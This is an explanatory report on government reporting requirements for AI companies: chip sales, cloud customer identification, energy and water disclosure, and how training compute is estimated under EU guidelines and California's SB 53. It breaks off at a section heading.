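# Using reporting requirements to collect data on AI companies' growth, compute and resource use

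## What are reporting requirements for AI companies, and why do governments want the data?

A reporting requirement is a legal duty to give specified information to a public body, whether or not that body publishes it. Banks, power companies and drug makers have reported to regulators for decades. In the last few years, governments in the United States and Europe have begun to ask AI companies for similar information, mainly how much computing power they use and how much electricity and water their data centers consume. Some proposals would add revenue, investment and the use of AI in research.

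Reporting requirements are easily confused with several similar arrangements. Public disclosure makes information available to anyone, and it can be voluntary or compulsory. Google voluntarily publishes water figures in an annual environmental report, whereas the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. A one-off notification concerns a single event, such as a company's plan to start a very large training run, while periodic reports let officials compare this year with last. In a statistical survey, an agency asks many businesses the same questions in order to publish totals, and it usually keeps the individual answers confidential. Surveys can be optional or compulsory. American electricity distributors, for example, must tell the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, how much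 electricity they sold each year and at what price. An audit checks whether a statement is true by examining records, meters or the machines themselves. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sketches a path on which companies first report on their large data centres and inspectors later check the reports against what they find on site.

### Compute, training and inference

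AI models run on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Engineers measure this computing power, or compute, by counting either chips or operations. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single piece of arithmetic, and a chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second.

Training a model means using chips to adjust its internal numbers repeatedly until it predicts its training data well. The total number of operations this takes is the model's training compute. Belfield puts this at about 2 × 10^21 FLOP for GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, and 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, released in 2023, a ten-thousandfold increase in four years.

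Inference means running the finished model to produce outputs. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, but a cluster of a few GPUs can run a copy of it. Companies with many users run many copies, so inference can still use a large share of their chips.

### Who holds which facts

The relevant facts lie with different businesses along the AI value chain, the series of companies that turns chips into AI services.

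| Business | Facts it holds | Facts it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | How many AI chips they sold, of which type, to which buyers | What the buyers, or later owners, run on the chips |
| Data centre owners | The building's power capacity, electricity bills and water use | What tenants' servers are doing |
| Cloud providers | How many chips they have installed, how busy the chips are, which customers rent them | The customer's purpose and finances |
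| Model developers | Training runs, experiments, revenue and costs | Electricity and water use on rented machines |
| Companies that deploy models | What they use AI for, and what they earn or save by it | Nearly everything about how the model came to exist |
| Electricity utilities (outside the chain, but suppliers to it) | Each site's metered use and peak demand | Which kind of computing causes the demand |

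Chip makers are the easiest to question because there are few of them. Barnett notes that a small number of factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips, and Belfield counts only one to three companies at many steps of the supply chain. However, chip makers know little about what happens to the chips after they sell them.

Renting causes most of the reporting problems further along the supply chain. A colocation data centre rents space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own servers. Its owner typically controls only the building, as Koomey points out in *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, and so can report the electricity used without knowing how much went to AI. A developer that rents chips from a cloud provider knows what it trained but needs the provider to tell it how much energy the training took. A regulator who wants to know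 how much energy a training run used may therefore have to question two companies, or require one to pass figures to the other. Google is an exception because it designs chips, runs data centres, rents out computing and develops models.

When a data centre applies for a connection, its operator states the site's peak demand. From this the utility learns how much equipment to build, but little about how demand will change from hour to hour or second to second. Only operators have the figures on chip utilisation, installed computing capacity and the mix of training and inference, according to Maksimov's *Information Is Power*, a paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants compulsory reporting by data centres.

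### Why governments want the figures

The US argument for compulsory energy reporting dates to the Arab oil embargo of 1973. Queues formed at petrol stations, and officials found that they had no credible statistics to act on because they had relied on what energy companies chose to tell them. Maksimov recounts that this bred suspicion, and that one senator said at a 1974 hearing that citizens were asking whether there was really a shortage at all. Congress responded that year by creating the Federal Energy Administration, with power to collect data from energy producers and consumers, and in 1976 it set up the statistical office that became the Energy Information Administration (EIA). The 1974 law still requires businesses engaged in "major energy consumption" to provide the data the agency prescribes, so the EIA, which is now surveying data centres for the first time, may not need a new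 law to make its questions compulsory.

The most immediate use of the data is planning the power grid. Maksimov cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projection that data centres will grow from 4.4 percent of American electricity use to between 6.7 and 12 percent by 2028, a range wide enough to make planning difficult. Utilities rely on data centres' own forecasts when deciding whether to build expensive new equipment, and they often pass the cost on to households. If the forecasts are too high, customers pay for equipment that sits idle, and if they are too low, the region may run short of power.

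Planners also need to know how a data centre's load behaves. Training can make a site's demand jump or drop in under a second, as the machines alternate between computing and saving their progress, while demand from inference follows users' daily habits. In Virginia, a voltage fluctuation once caused 60 data centres to switch to their own generators, and grid operators urgently had to cut power station output to deal with the surplus. Engineers can simulate such events only if they have the site's protection settings and a model of its load. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, issued its highest level of alert about computing loads, and the first action it urged was to collect detailed information on them. *To better understand AI's growing energy use, analysts need a data revolution* (Koomey, 2024) describes a similar,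 earlier problem with cryptocurrency mining. Mining's electricity demand rose rapidly after a long quiet period, and energy analysts struggled to explain the growth to policymakers.

A second use is early warning of more capable models. Belfield wrote that, until recently, governments learned about a new leading model when its developer announced it, unless the company chose to tell them sooner. Nobody knows for certain what a model can do until after training, and sometimes not until after release, so advance reports are usually based on the size of the planned training run, which can be measured beforehand. The law sets a compute threshold, such as 10^26 FLOP, and a company that expects to cross it must tell the government. Belfield argues that this is a light burden, because only a few companies can afford such runs and they do them once or twice a year.

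The argument depends on compute being a reliable indicator of a model's ability, and compute is becoming less reliable. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Even at the low end, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train now would take roughly 10^25 in two years, so a fixed threshold would gradually miss models as able as those it once covered. Developers can also get better results from a finished model by letting it run longer on each problem, which training compute does not include. Compute reports are therefore less useful as a warning, though they would still show how quickly the largest companies are scaling up.

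Governments also want the data for economic statistics. The EIA and the Census Bureau have for decades collected, anonymised and published data on the other major energy-consuming sectors. Eric Masanet, who studies data centre energy at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told a House subcommittee in February 2026 that data centres are the exception, according to a summary by his department, the Bren School. AI developers also disclose little about costs and usage. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that two of thirteen companies disclosed what their flagship model cost to build. IBM put its model at about $10 million, including $2 million for the final pre-training run, and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gave a figure of $7–8 million. No company published detailed statistics on how much its flagship was used. Without data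 on costs and usage, outsiders cannot work out whether a company is likely to recover what it spent on a model.

Finally, officials want to check whether companies keep their promises. On 4 March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), a commitment to "build, bring, or buy" the energy their data centres need so that households do not bear the cost. POWER Magazine reported that they also agreed to pay for contracted power whether or not they use it. In July President Trump announced that the pledge had about 200 signatories, including 23 Republican governors and several large utilities, but it is still non-binding. The Guardian's *Environmentalists are rolling their eyes at Trump's "ratepayer protection pledge"* (2026) quoted a Sierra Club director who complained that the companies had "done nothing to show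 their work". *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge* (Patel, 2026) reported that Congress was moving in the same week to write similar protections into law.

To judge whether a signatory has kept this pledge, an official would need to know the rate each data centre pays, the cost of the grid upgrades it triggered and how the utility divided that cost among its customers. But contracts between data centres and utilities are often confidential. Three weeks after the signing, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to the EIA asking it to collect this information from every large data centre each year, along with hourly, annual and peak consumption (Senator Warren's office, 2026). In *Letters from Ranking Member Blumenthal to Public Utility Commissions*, Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked state regulators about non-disclosure agreements that keep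 energy and water figures from the public.

### What companies publish unprompted

Companies already publish some of this data voluntarily. In 2024 Masanet, Nuoa Lei and Jonathan Koomey examined thirteen major operators of AI data centres. According to Maksimov, one, Google, disclosed the electricity use of its AI hardware, and two, Meta and Apple, regularly reported the electricity use of their data centres separately. Most large operators gave a single total for the whole organisation, which for Amazon could include warehouses and grocery shops as well as data centres.

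Little had changed by the time of Masanet's testimony. For individual sites, Apple published electricity use, Meta published electricity use and water withdrawals, and Google published water withdrawals and consumption. Other operators published company-wide or regional totals, or nothing. The figures appear in annual reports on the previous year, so they are out of date when analysts get them.

Efficiency ratios are easier to find. Koomey's review, which Amazon's cloud division paid for, covered the world's top twenty data centre companies. Thirteen published company-wide averages for both power usage effectiveness (a site's total energy divided by the energy its computers use) and water usage effectiveness (litres of water per kilowatt-hour of computing). The other seven published no water ratio. But a company with good ratios can still use large amounts of energy and water, and a town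 can't use a company-wide average to work out how much its local data centre uses.

The best measure of what model developers disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies on 100 yes-or-no questions. The thirteen companies in the latest edition, of December 2025, averaged 41, compared with averages of 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Some of the fall since 2024 is due to changes in the index, because 55 of the questions were new and the researchers tightened others. Those changes don't explain why participation also fell. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30 percent of the companies the researchers approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its model's training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

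Nine of the questions concern compute, including its energy use, carbon emissions and water use. Companies met 26 percent of them on average, but IBM and Writer met all nine. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, met 44 percent, AI21 Labs and Meta 22 percent, and Alibaba, Amazon, Google and xAI 11 percent. Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral and OpenAI met none. Only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute, energy and water used in their final training run, and ten of the thirteen companies gave no environmental information.

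Dependence on cloud providers does not excuse the zeros, because the researchers awarded the point to any developer that said it lacked a figure and named the company that held it. They also observed that the developers of the models thought to have used the most compute disclosed the least about it.

### Whether voluntary disclosure is enough

There is a reasonable case that governments should leave disclosure to the companies. *Why Responsible AI Growth Depends on Industry Transparency* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) summarised an argument by Vandenbergh, Thorpe and Gilligan that publishing energy figures would let customers choose models they approve of and give some companies a comparative advantage. The index lends this some support, as its three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. Outside pressure also seems to have increased disclosure. Scores rose by 21 points between 2023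 and 2024, when the researchers first asked companies for reports, and every company assessed in both years published something new. An industry can also pool its data without a law. Masanet pointed Congress to the cement industry's "Getting the Numbers Right" scheme, which protects trade secrets while giving analysts figures they can use.

Making reporting mandatory does not guarantee that companies will disclose the data. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no training data summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI, although the AI Act's duty to publish them was already in force.

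The gains from voluntary disclosure did not last, and the gaps are widest at the companies of most interest. A grid planner or a national security official has little use for a full account from Writer if OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models are far larger, give none. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies may deliberately withhold information about their compute because they regard it as a competitive advantage. If so, the prospect of customers' goodwill is unlikely to persuade them to disclose it. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported on a July 2026 review by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier safety commitments. Companies have much the same incentive to retreat from unenforced promises about electricity or chips.

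The burden of reporting does not look prohibitive either. Many American operators already report detailed figures for their individual European sites, because EU law requires it. Blankvoort and colleagues found that small open-source teams had written good training-data summaries, so the large developers whose summaries are missing could hardly claim that the task is too difficult. Governments can also enforce a legal duty to report, whereas companies can stop answering a university's questionnaire without breaking any rule, as several did in 2025.

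## What could chip sellers and cloud providers report?

To find out how much computing power AI companies have, a government can ask each company or the much smaller group of businesses that supply the chips. According to Barnett, the vast majority of the chips, weighted by performance, are also concentrated in relatively few large data centres.

Supplier records are more useful for tracking new chips than old ones. Barnett considers it much easier to follow new production than to find chips already distributed, and smuggled chips may leave no formal records. A government that starts collecting sales data late will therefore have a gap in its data that is hard to fill.

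### What each supplier knows

A chip maker can report the type, number, price, sale date and buyer of the chips it sells. It knows less about resale, because many buyers are server makers or distributors. Tracking chips further would require a law that makes each reseller report the next buyer. Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, shows why officials care about resale. It was accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China, and in November 2026 the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, its export blacklist (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

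A cloud provider can report how large its clusters are, where they are and who rents them. Most of this is already in its billing system. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists hardware configuration, chip-hours (one chip in use for one hour), network layout and power draw among the data that providers keep for commercial reasons. But each provider has data only on its own machines. A customer can split its work between several providers, and a developer that runs its own data centre does not appear in any provider's rental records. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

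The owner, operator and user of a chip are often three different companies. An investment vehicle may own the chips, a data centre company may run them, and a model developer may rent them. If all three report the same 10,000 chips, an official who adds up the forms will count 30,000. Officials can prevent this by requiring each company to report its role and the chips' serial numbers.

### Counting different chips in one unit

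Chips differ so much in speed that a count of them means little. Analysts often convert chip counts into "H100 equivalents", named after a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. American export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Multiplying by the bits keeps the result about the same for different number lengths, because a chip usually works about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long. The H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 1,979 trillion 8-bit ones, and its TPP is about 15,800 either way.

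The strictest controls apply to data centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800. They also apply to those with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their "performance density" (TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres) is 5.92 or more (Cleary Trade Watch, *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China*, 2025). Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers and kept it below these limits. The table gives Nvidia's specifications for the H20 and three other chips, with TPP rounded.

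| Chip | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes/s) | Link to other chips (gigabytes/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 2,400 | 4.0 | 900 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,800 | 3.35 | 900 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,800 | 4.8 | 900 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8.0 | 1,800 |

Suppose a provider has 10,000 each of the H20, H100 and H200. By peak speed, an H20 counts as 148 / 989, or 0.15, of an H100, and an H200 counts as exactly one. The provider has 1,500 + 10,000 + 10,000 = 21,500 H100 equivalents. By memory bandwidth, which is how fast a chip can read a model's numbers from its memory, an H20 counts as 1.19 H100s and an H200 as 1.43, so the total is just over 36,000.

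Both totals are valid, because the right measure depends on what the chips are used for. Training usually keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy, so peak speed is a fair guide to training performance. Inference often waits for memory, and in many cases an H20 can generate text about as fast as an H100, although it is far slower at training. Large training runs also depend on the links between chips, which exchange results continually, and an H20's links are as fast as an H100's.

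A chip's value in H100 equivalents also depends on the number format. A B200 is worth 2.3 H100s in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. But it can also perform 9,000 trillion operations a second in 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 doesn't support, so it is worth 4.5 H100s if each chip is measured at its fastest. That comparison is fair only if the customer's AI model still works well with 4-bit numbers. A regulator would do better to collect chip models and quantities and do the conversion itself than to ask each company for a total in H100 equivalents.

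### What sales in dollars leave out

Quarterly accounts are a poor substitute for chip counts. Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the three months to October 2026, about 93 percent of it (roughly $108 billion) from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). If all the data centre revenue came from chips, Nvidia would have sold 3.6 million at $30,000 each, or about 2.2 million at $50,000 each. But that revenue also includes networking equipment. Revenue can also grow without more chips being sold, if prices rise or customers choose more expensive models.

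The accounts contain little information about where chips end up. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion in the same quarter from selling less advanced chips to China. That figure does not show how many chips reached China through other countries or how many chips Chinese companies rented abroad. Nvidia's revenue also excludes the chips that Google designs for its own data centres, and it does not fall when a customer retires old hardware.

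### Export licences

Export licensing already produces records by buyer and quantity, though mainly for restricted destinations. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, began to judge some chip exports to China case by case instead of presuming refusal, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Records that a House committee chairman released in November show that by 11 May the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. But as Lau and colleagues note, none had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted its H200 shipments to China. License approvals can therefore far exceed deliveries.

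A new rule comes closer to a proper sales report. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the agency sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what each monthly report must contain:

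- the parties to the sale and their ultimate parent companies
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the export classification, product name and stock code
- the TPP, quantity and date

Reports are due on the first business day of the following month, so the first was due on 1 December. They should give officials good data, but only on sales to American companies in five countries. The rule requires no such report on chips that stay in the United States or go to Europe. Further up the supply chain, an earlier rule added quarterly reporting tied to certain chip designers, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains.

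The Commerce Department had considered asking for much more. Under a draft rule from early 2026, it would have quickly approved shipments of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports that operators of medium-sized installations would have had to disclose their business activities and how they used the infrastructure, and let American officials inspect the site. The department withdrew the draft in March.

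### Identifying cloud customers

Export controls on chips do not by themselves stop a company from renting them. To address this, the Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). According to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024), it would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report the use of their services for large AI training runs.

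The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, objected to the amount of personal data that providers would have to store, including names, addresses, phone numbers, card numbers and the time and internet address of every login. CDT pointed out in *Department of Commerce "Know Your AI Customer Rule" Must Protect Privacy* that providers would also need documents from American users to establish that they were American. It also argued that a US privacy law, the Stored Communications Act, bars providers from handing over some of the data without a subpoena or similar legal process.

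Comments on the Department of Commerce's proposed know-your-customer rule for cloud providers closed on 29 April 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *Executive Order for Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS) providers* records no later step. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still lists the proposal as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

The November 2026 rule covers cloud customers differently. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' individual TPP values. An H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s or about 330 B200s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of 750 H100s.

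To comply, data centre operators have to know a good deal about their customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the rule also covers a customer's own customers, for example when a company elsewhere rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company. Data centres that share workloads count together. The firm notes that the rule is unclear on whether to add up the computing used by separate restricted customers. Data centres that already serve such customers on a large scale need a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue.

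Most of the resulting information will stay with companies. If a data centre refuses to explain how it screens customers, the law presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use, so exporters have a strong reason to ask. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to track the computing power they allocate to each customer group across linked sites. A cloud reporting requirement would need the same data. The government receives licence applications, and a filing when computing power is used only for a system that recommends products or posts. Unlike the 2024 proposal, the rule does not cover foreign companies that rent chips inside the United States.

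### Chip location, registries and stockpiles

A sales report gives a chip's first destination, and the Chip Security Act would help officials check whether it stayed there. The bill would require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that leave the United States. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes inspections, company attestations and location signals as possible mechanisms. Location signals, or pings, limit how far away a chip can be by timing its reply to a server. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. This can show that a chip has left Singapore for Beijing, but not which building it is in.

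The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that the approved version did not make location tracking compulsory and allowed existing security practices to count. It also gave the Commerce Department a year to write rules on reporting unapproved movements and changes of end user. Rehman, a blogger, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the text calls for "periodic" inspections, which need not be surprise visits, so an owner could move illicit chips before the auditors arrive.

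The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could meet them. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can locate processors for government audits. Eastland reports that on 3 December the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to include the bill in the annual defence act. Congress had not yet passed that act, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

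A chip registry would go further, recording each chip at the factory and updating its entry at every sale, much as a vehicle registry does. The idea appears mainly in research on international agreements. Ansari mentions a proposal by Ramiah and colleagues that combines registries with limits on how much computing a chip may do, and Barnett's plan would have states track production so that new chips go only to monitored data centres. Neither proposal is law, and a registry would miss smuggled chips because it depends on sellers to report each transfer.

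Under stockpile reporting, companies would instead report how many chips they hold on a given date. They could work this out by adding the year's purchases to last year's holdings and subtracting chips sold, lost or retired. Officials could then compare the reported holdings with chip makers' sales. A 2023 US executive order required something similar for large computing clusters, until the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. Malaysia may soon collect some of this data. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. Barnett warns that governments expecting future limits on AI might stockpile chips in advance, and may refuse to include military data centres in any count.

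## How is the compute used to train a model defined and calculated?

A list of a company's chips shows how much computing it could do, but not how much went into training a particular model. There is no direct reading of that amount, so developers estimate it from the hardware they used or from the model's design.

The most detailed official instructions are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. They give "training compute" two meanings. For most general-purpose models, it means the operations that directly update the model's parameters (its internal numbers). The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if this count is above 10^23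 FLOP and the model can generate language, or images or video from text. Cumulative training compute also includes everything else that contributed to the model's capabilities. If it exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties.

California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, applies above a threshold ten times higher, 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". According to *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications.

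### Estimating from the machines

The Commission's hardware-based method multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

- C is the training compute, in FLOP.
- N is the number of GPUs or other chips.
- L is how long they run, in seconds.
- H is the peak speed of each chip, in FLOP/s.
- U is the chips' average utilisation, the share of peak speed that they achieve.

If the chips differ, the developer uses an average speed weighted by the number of each type. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results. In one of the Commission's examples, a language model took 370,000 GPU-hours to train on H100 chips. Multiplying those hours by 3,600 seconds per hour, a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 50 percent gives about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

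Utilisation is the least certain of the four factors. Suppose a developer runs 30,000 chips for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds), and each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, close to that of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. At full speed, the chips would perform 2.33 × 10^26 operations.

| Utilisation | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.7 × 10^25 | No |
| 40% | 9.3 × 10^25 | No |
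| 45% | 1.05 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 60% | 1.4 × 10^26 | Yes |

The chips and dates are the same in every row, so whether the model crosses California's threshold depends only on utilisation, and the dividing line is just under 43 percent. All four rows are realistic. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that language model training typically achieves between 20 and 60 percent utilisation. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory and for earlier calculations to finish. It is much easier to tell whether the model crosses the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because this cluster would pass it in less than ten days at 40 percent utilisation.

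Utilisation is also easy to misreport. Monitoring software often displays the share of time that a chip is busy, which can be close to 100 percent while the chip does less than half the arithmetic it could. The Commission asks for the "average percentage of GPU utilisation" without specifying which measure, whereas Erben and colleagues define it as a share of peak speed. A developer that entered 95 percent in the example above would report 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, more than twice the figure at 40 percent.

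### Estimating from the model

The architecture-based method counts the arithmetic that the model's design requires. Training text comes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In a forward pass the model processes the tokens and makes predictions, and in a backward pass the training software works out how to adjust each parameter. For each token, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter and the backward pass about four, so

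C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Repeats count, so a developer that goes through 61 billion tokens 164 times has a D of 10 trillion. In another of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

The formula works for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which activate only some of their parameters for each token, so Erben and colleagues count only the active ones. Otherwise, the compute estimate for a model that activates 100 billion of its trillion parameters per token would be ten times too high. The formula also ignores some operations whose number grows with the length of each text, but the error is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula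 gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25.

Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation, partly because developers may not want to disclose parameter counts and dataset sizes. They also recommend asking for estimates from both methods. Across 23 models for which they had both, the two estimates differed by an average factor of about 1.4, and they cite earlier work that puts the maximum at about 2. They propose taking the geometric mean of the two estimates, which is the square root of their product. A developer with estimates of 9 × 10^24 and 1.26 × 10^25 would then report about 1.06 × 10^25, just over the EU threshold. The Commission did not adopt this proposal and lets developers choose any method.

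Asking for both estimates provides a check only if the utilisation figure comes from an independent source. Engineers often calculate utilisation by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the operations needed per token, then dividing by peak speed. If they put that figure into the hardware formula, peak speed cancels out and the result is 6 × P × D again, so the two estimates agree even if the developer has misstated the number of tokens.

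### The permitted error

The European Commission accepts any estimate that is, "in the providers' best judgement", accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP is therefore stating that the true figure is between 6.3 × 10^24 and 1.17 × 10^25. For any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true value could be above or below the 10^25 threshold. The Commission goes by the estimate, so a developer whose figure is just below 10^25 need not notify the Commission but must keep tracking the total.

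A developer cannot use the margin to choose the lower of two very different estimates. In the example above, the higher estimate of 1.26 × 10^25 is 40 percent above the lower one, so the developer would need a reason to believe that the lower one was more accurate. It must also document its assumptions and the uncertainty. Developers that notify the Commission give the figure to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10^25, which is more precise than the method usually justifies. California's definition has no stated margin, although a few percentage points of utilisation can matter just as much there.

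### Which work counts

The formulas can give very different totals depending on what the developer includes. The table compares the Commission's rules for the 10^25 threshold with California's definition.

| Type of compute | European Commission | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed and experimental runs | Not counted if they only produce lessons for staff | Not mentioned |
| Synthetic data made by another model | Counted unless the data is public | Not mentioned |
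| Reinforcement learning | Counted, except for training separate reward models | Counted |
| Fine-tuning someone else's model | New provider if it takes over a third of the original compute | Added to the original run |
| Distillation | Training of the "teacher" not counted | Not mentioned |
| Arithmetic at different precision | Every operation counts equally | Integer and floating-point operations both count |

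Experiments are excluded because their results reach the final model only through what the staff learn from them. Erben and colleagues compare this to learning from other people's published research. A run that engineers resume from a saved copy still counts, because its updates survive in the model. The European Commission also excludes safety testing and other evaluations. The exclusions are harder to apply with the hardware method, which includes everything the chips did. A developer that runs experiments on the same cluster has to subtract them, and utilisation records cannot separate two programs that share a GPU. Because of the exclusions, a company's reported training runs can add up to much less than its total compute use.

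Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for training. The Commission counts the forward passes that produced it, including those for discarded samples. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Public synthetic data is exempt because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. Erben and colleagues had recommended excluding all reusable synthetic data, since it is hard to detect and can train many models. But they acknowledged that the Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation as something to count.

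Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data can greatly increase a model's total. Suppose a developer uses a model with a trillion active parameters to write 10 trillion tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on those tokens takes another 6 × 10^24, for a total of 2.6 × 10^25, well above the EU threshold of 10^25. If the data were public, the count would be only 6 × 10^24. A developer that buys synthetic data, or generates it with a model it can reach only through another company's service, may not know how much compute was used to generate it.

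In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task and training reinforces the successful ones. The attempts can use most of the compute. According to Erben and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind system that taught itself the board game Go, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move in its practice games and about 10^11 FLOP to learn from that move. Counting only the learning step would have missed more than 99 percent of the compute. Erben and colleagues would count the attempts because they depend on the state of the model at the time and are of little use for training a different one. The Commission's rule on unpublished synthetic data appears to cover such attempts, though the Commission does not mention them by name. California's definition includes compute for reinforcement learning but does not say whether that includes the attempts.

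Some training techniques add very little to a model's total compute. In one step of training Tülu 405B, an open model from the research institute AllenAI, the developers showed it pairs of good and bad answers to teach it to prefer the good ones. This took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the model's total. Erben and colleagues would let developers leave out detailed figures for techniques that together use less than 20 percent of the compute. The Commission has no such exemption, though its 30 percent margin makes small omissions less important.

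### Building on another company's model

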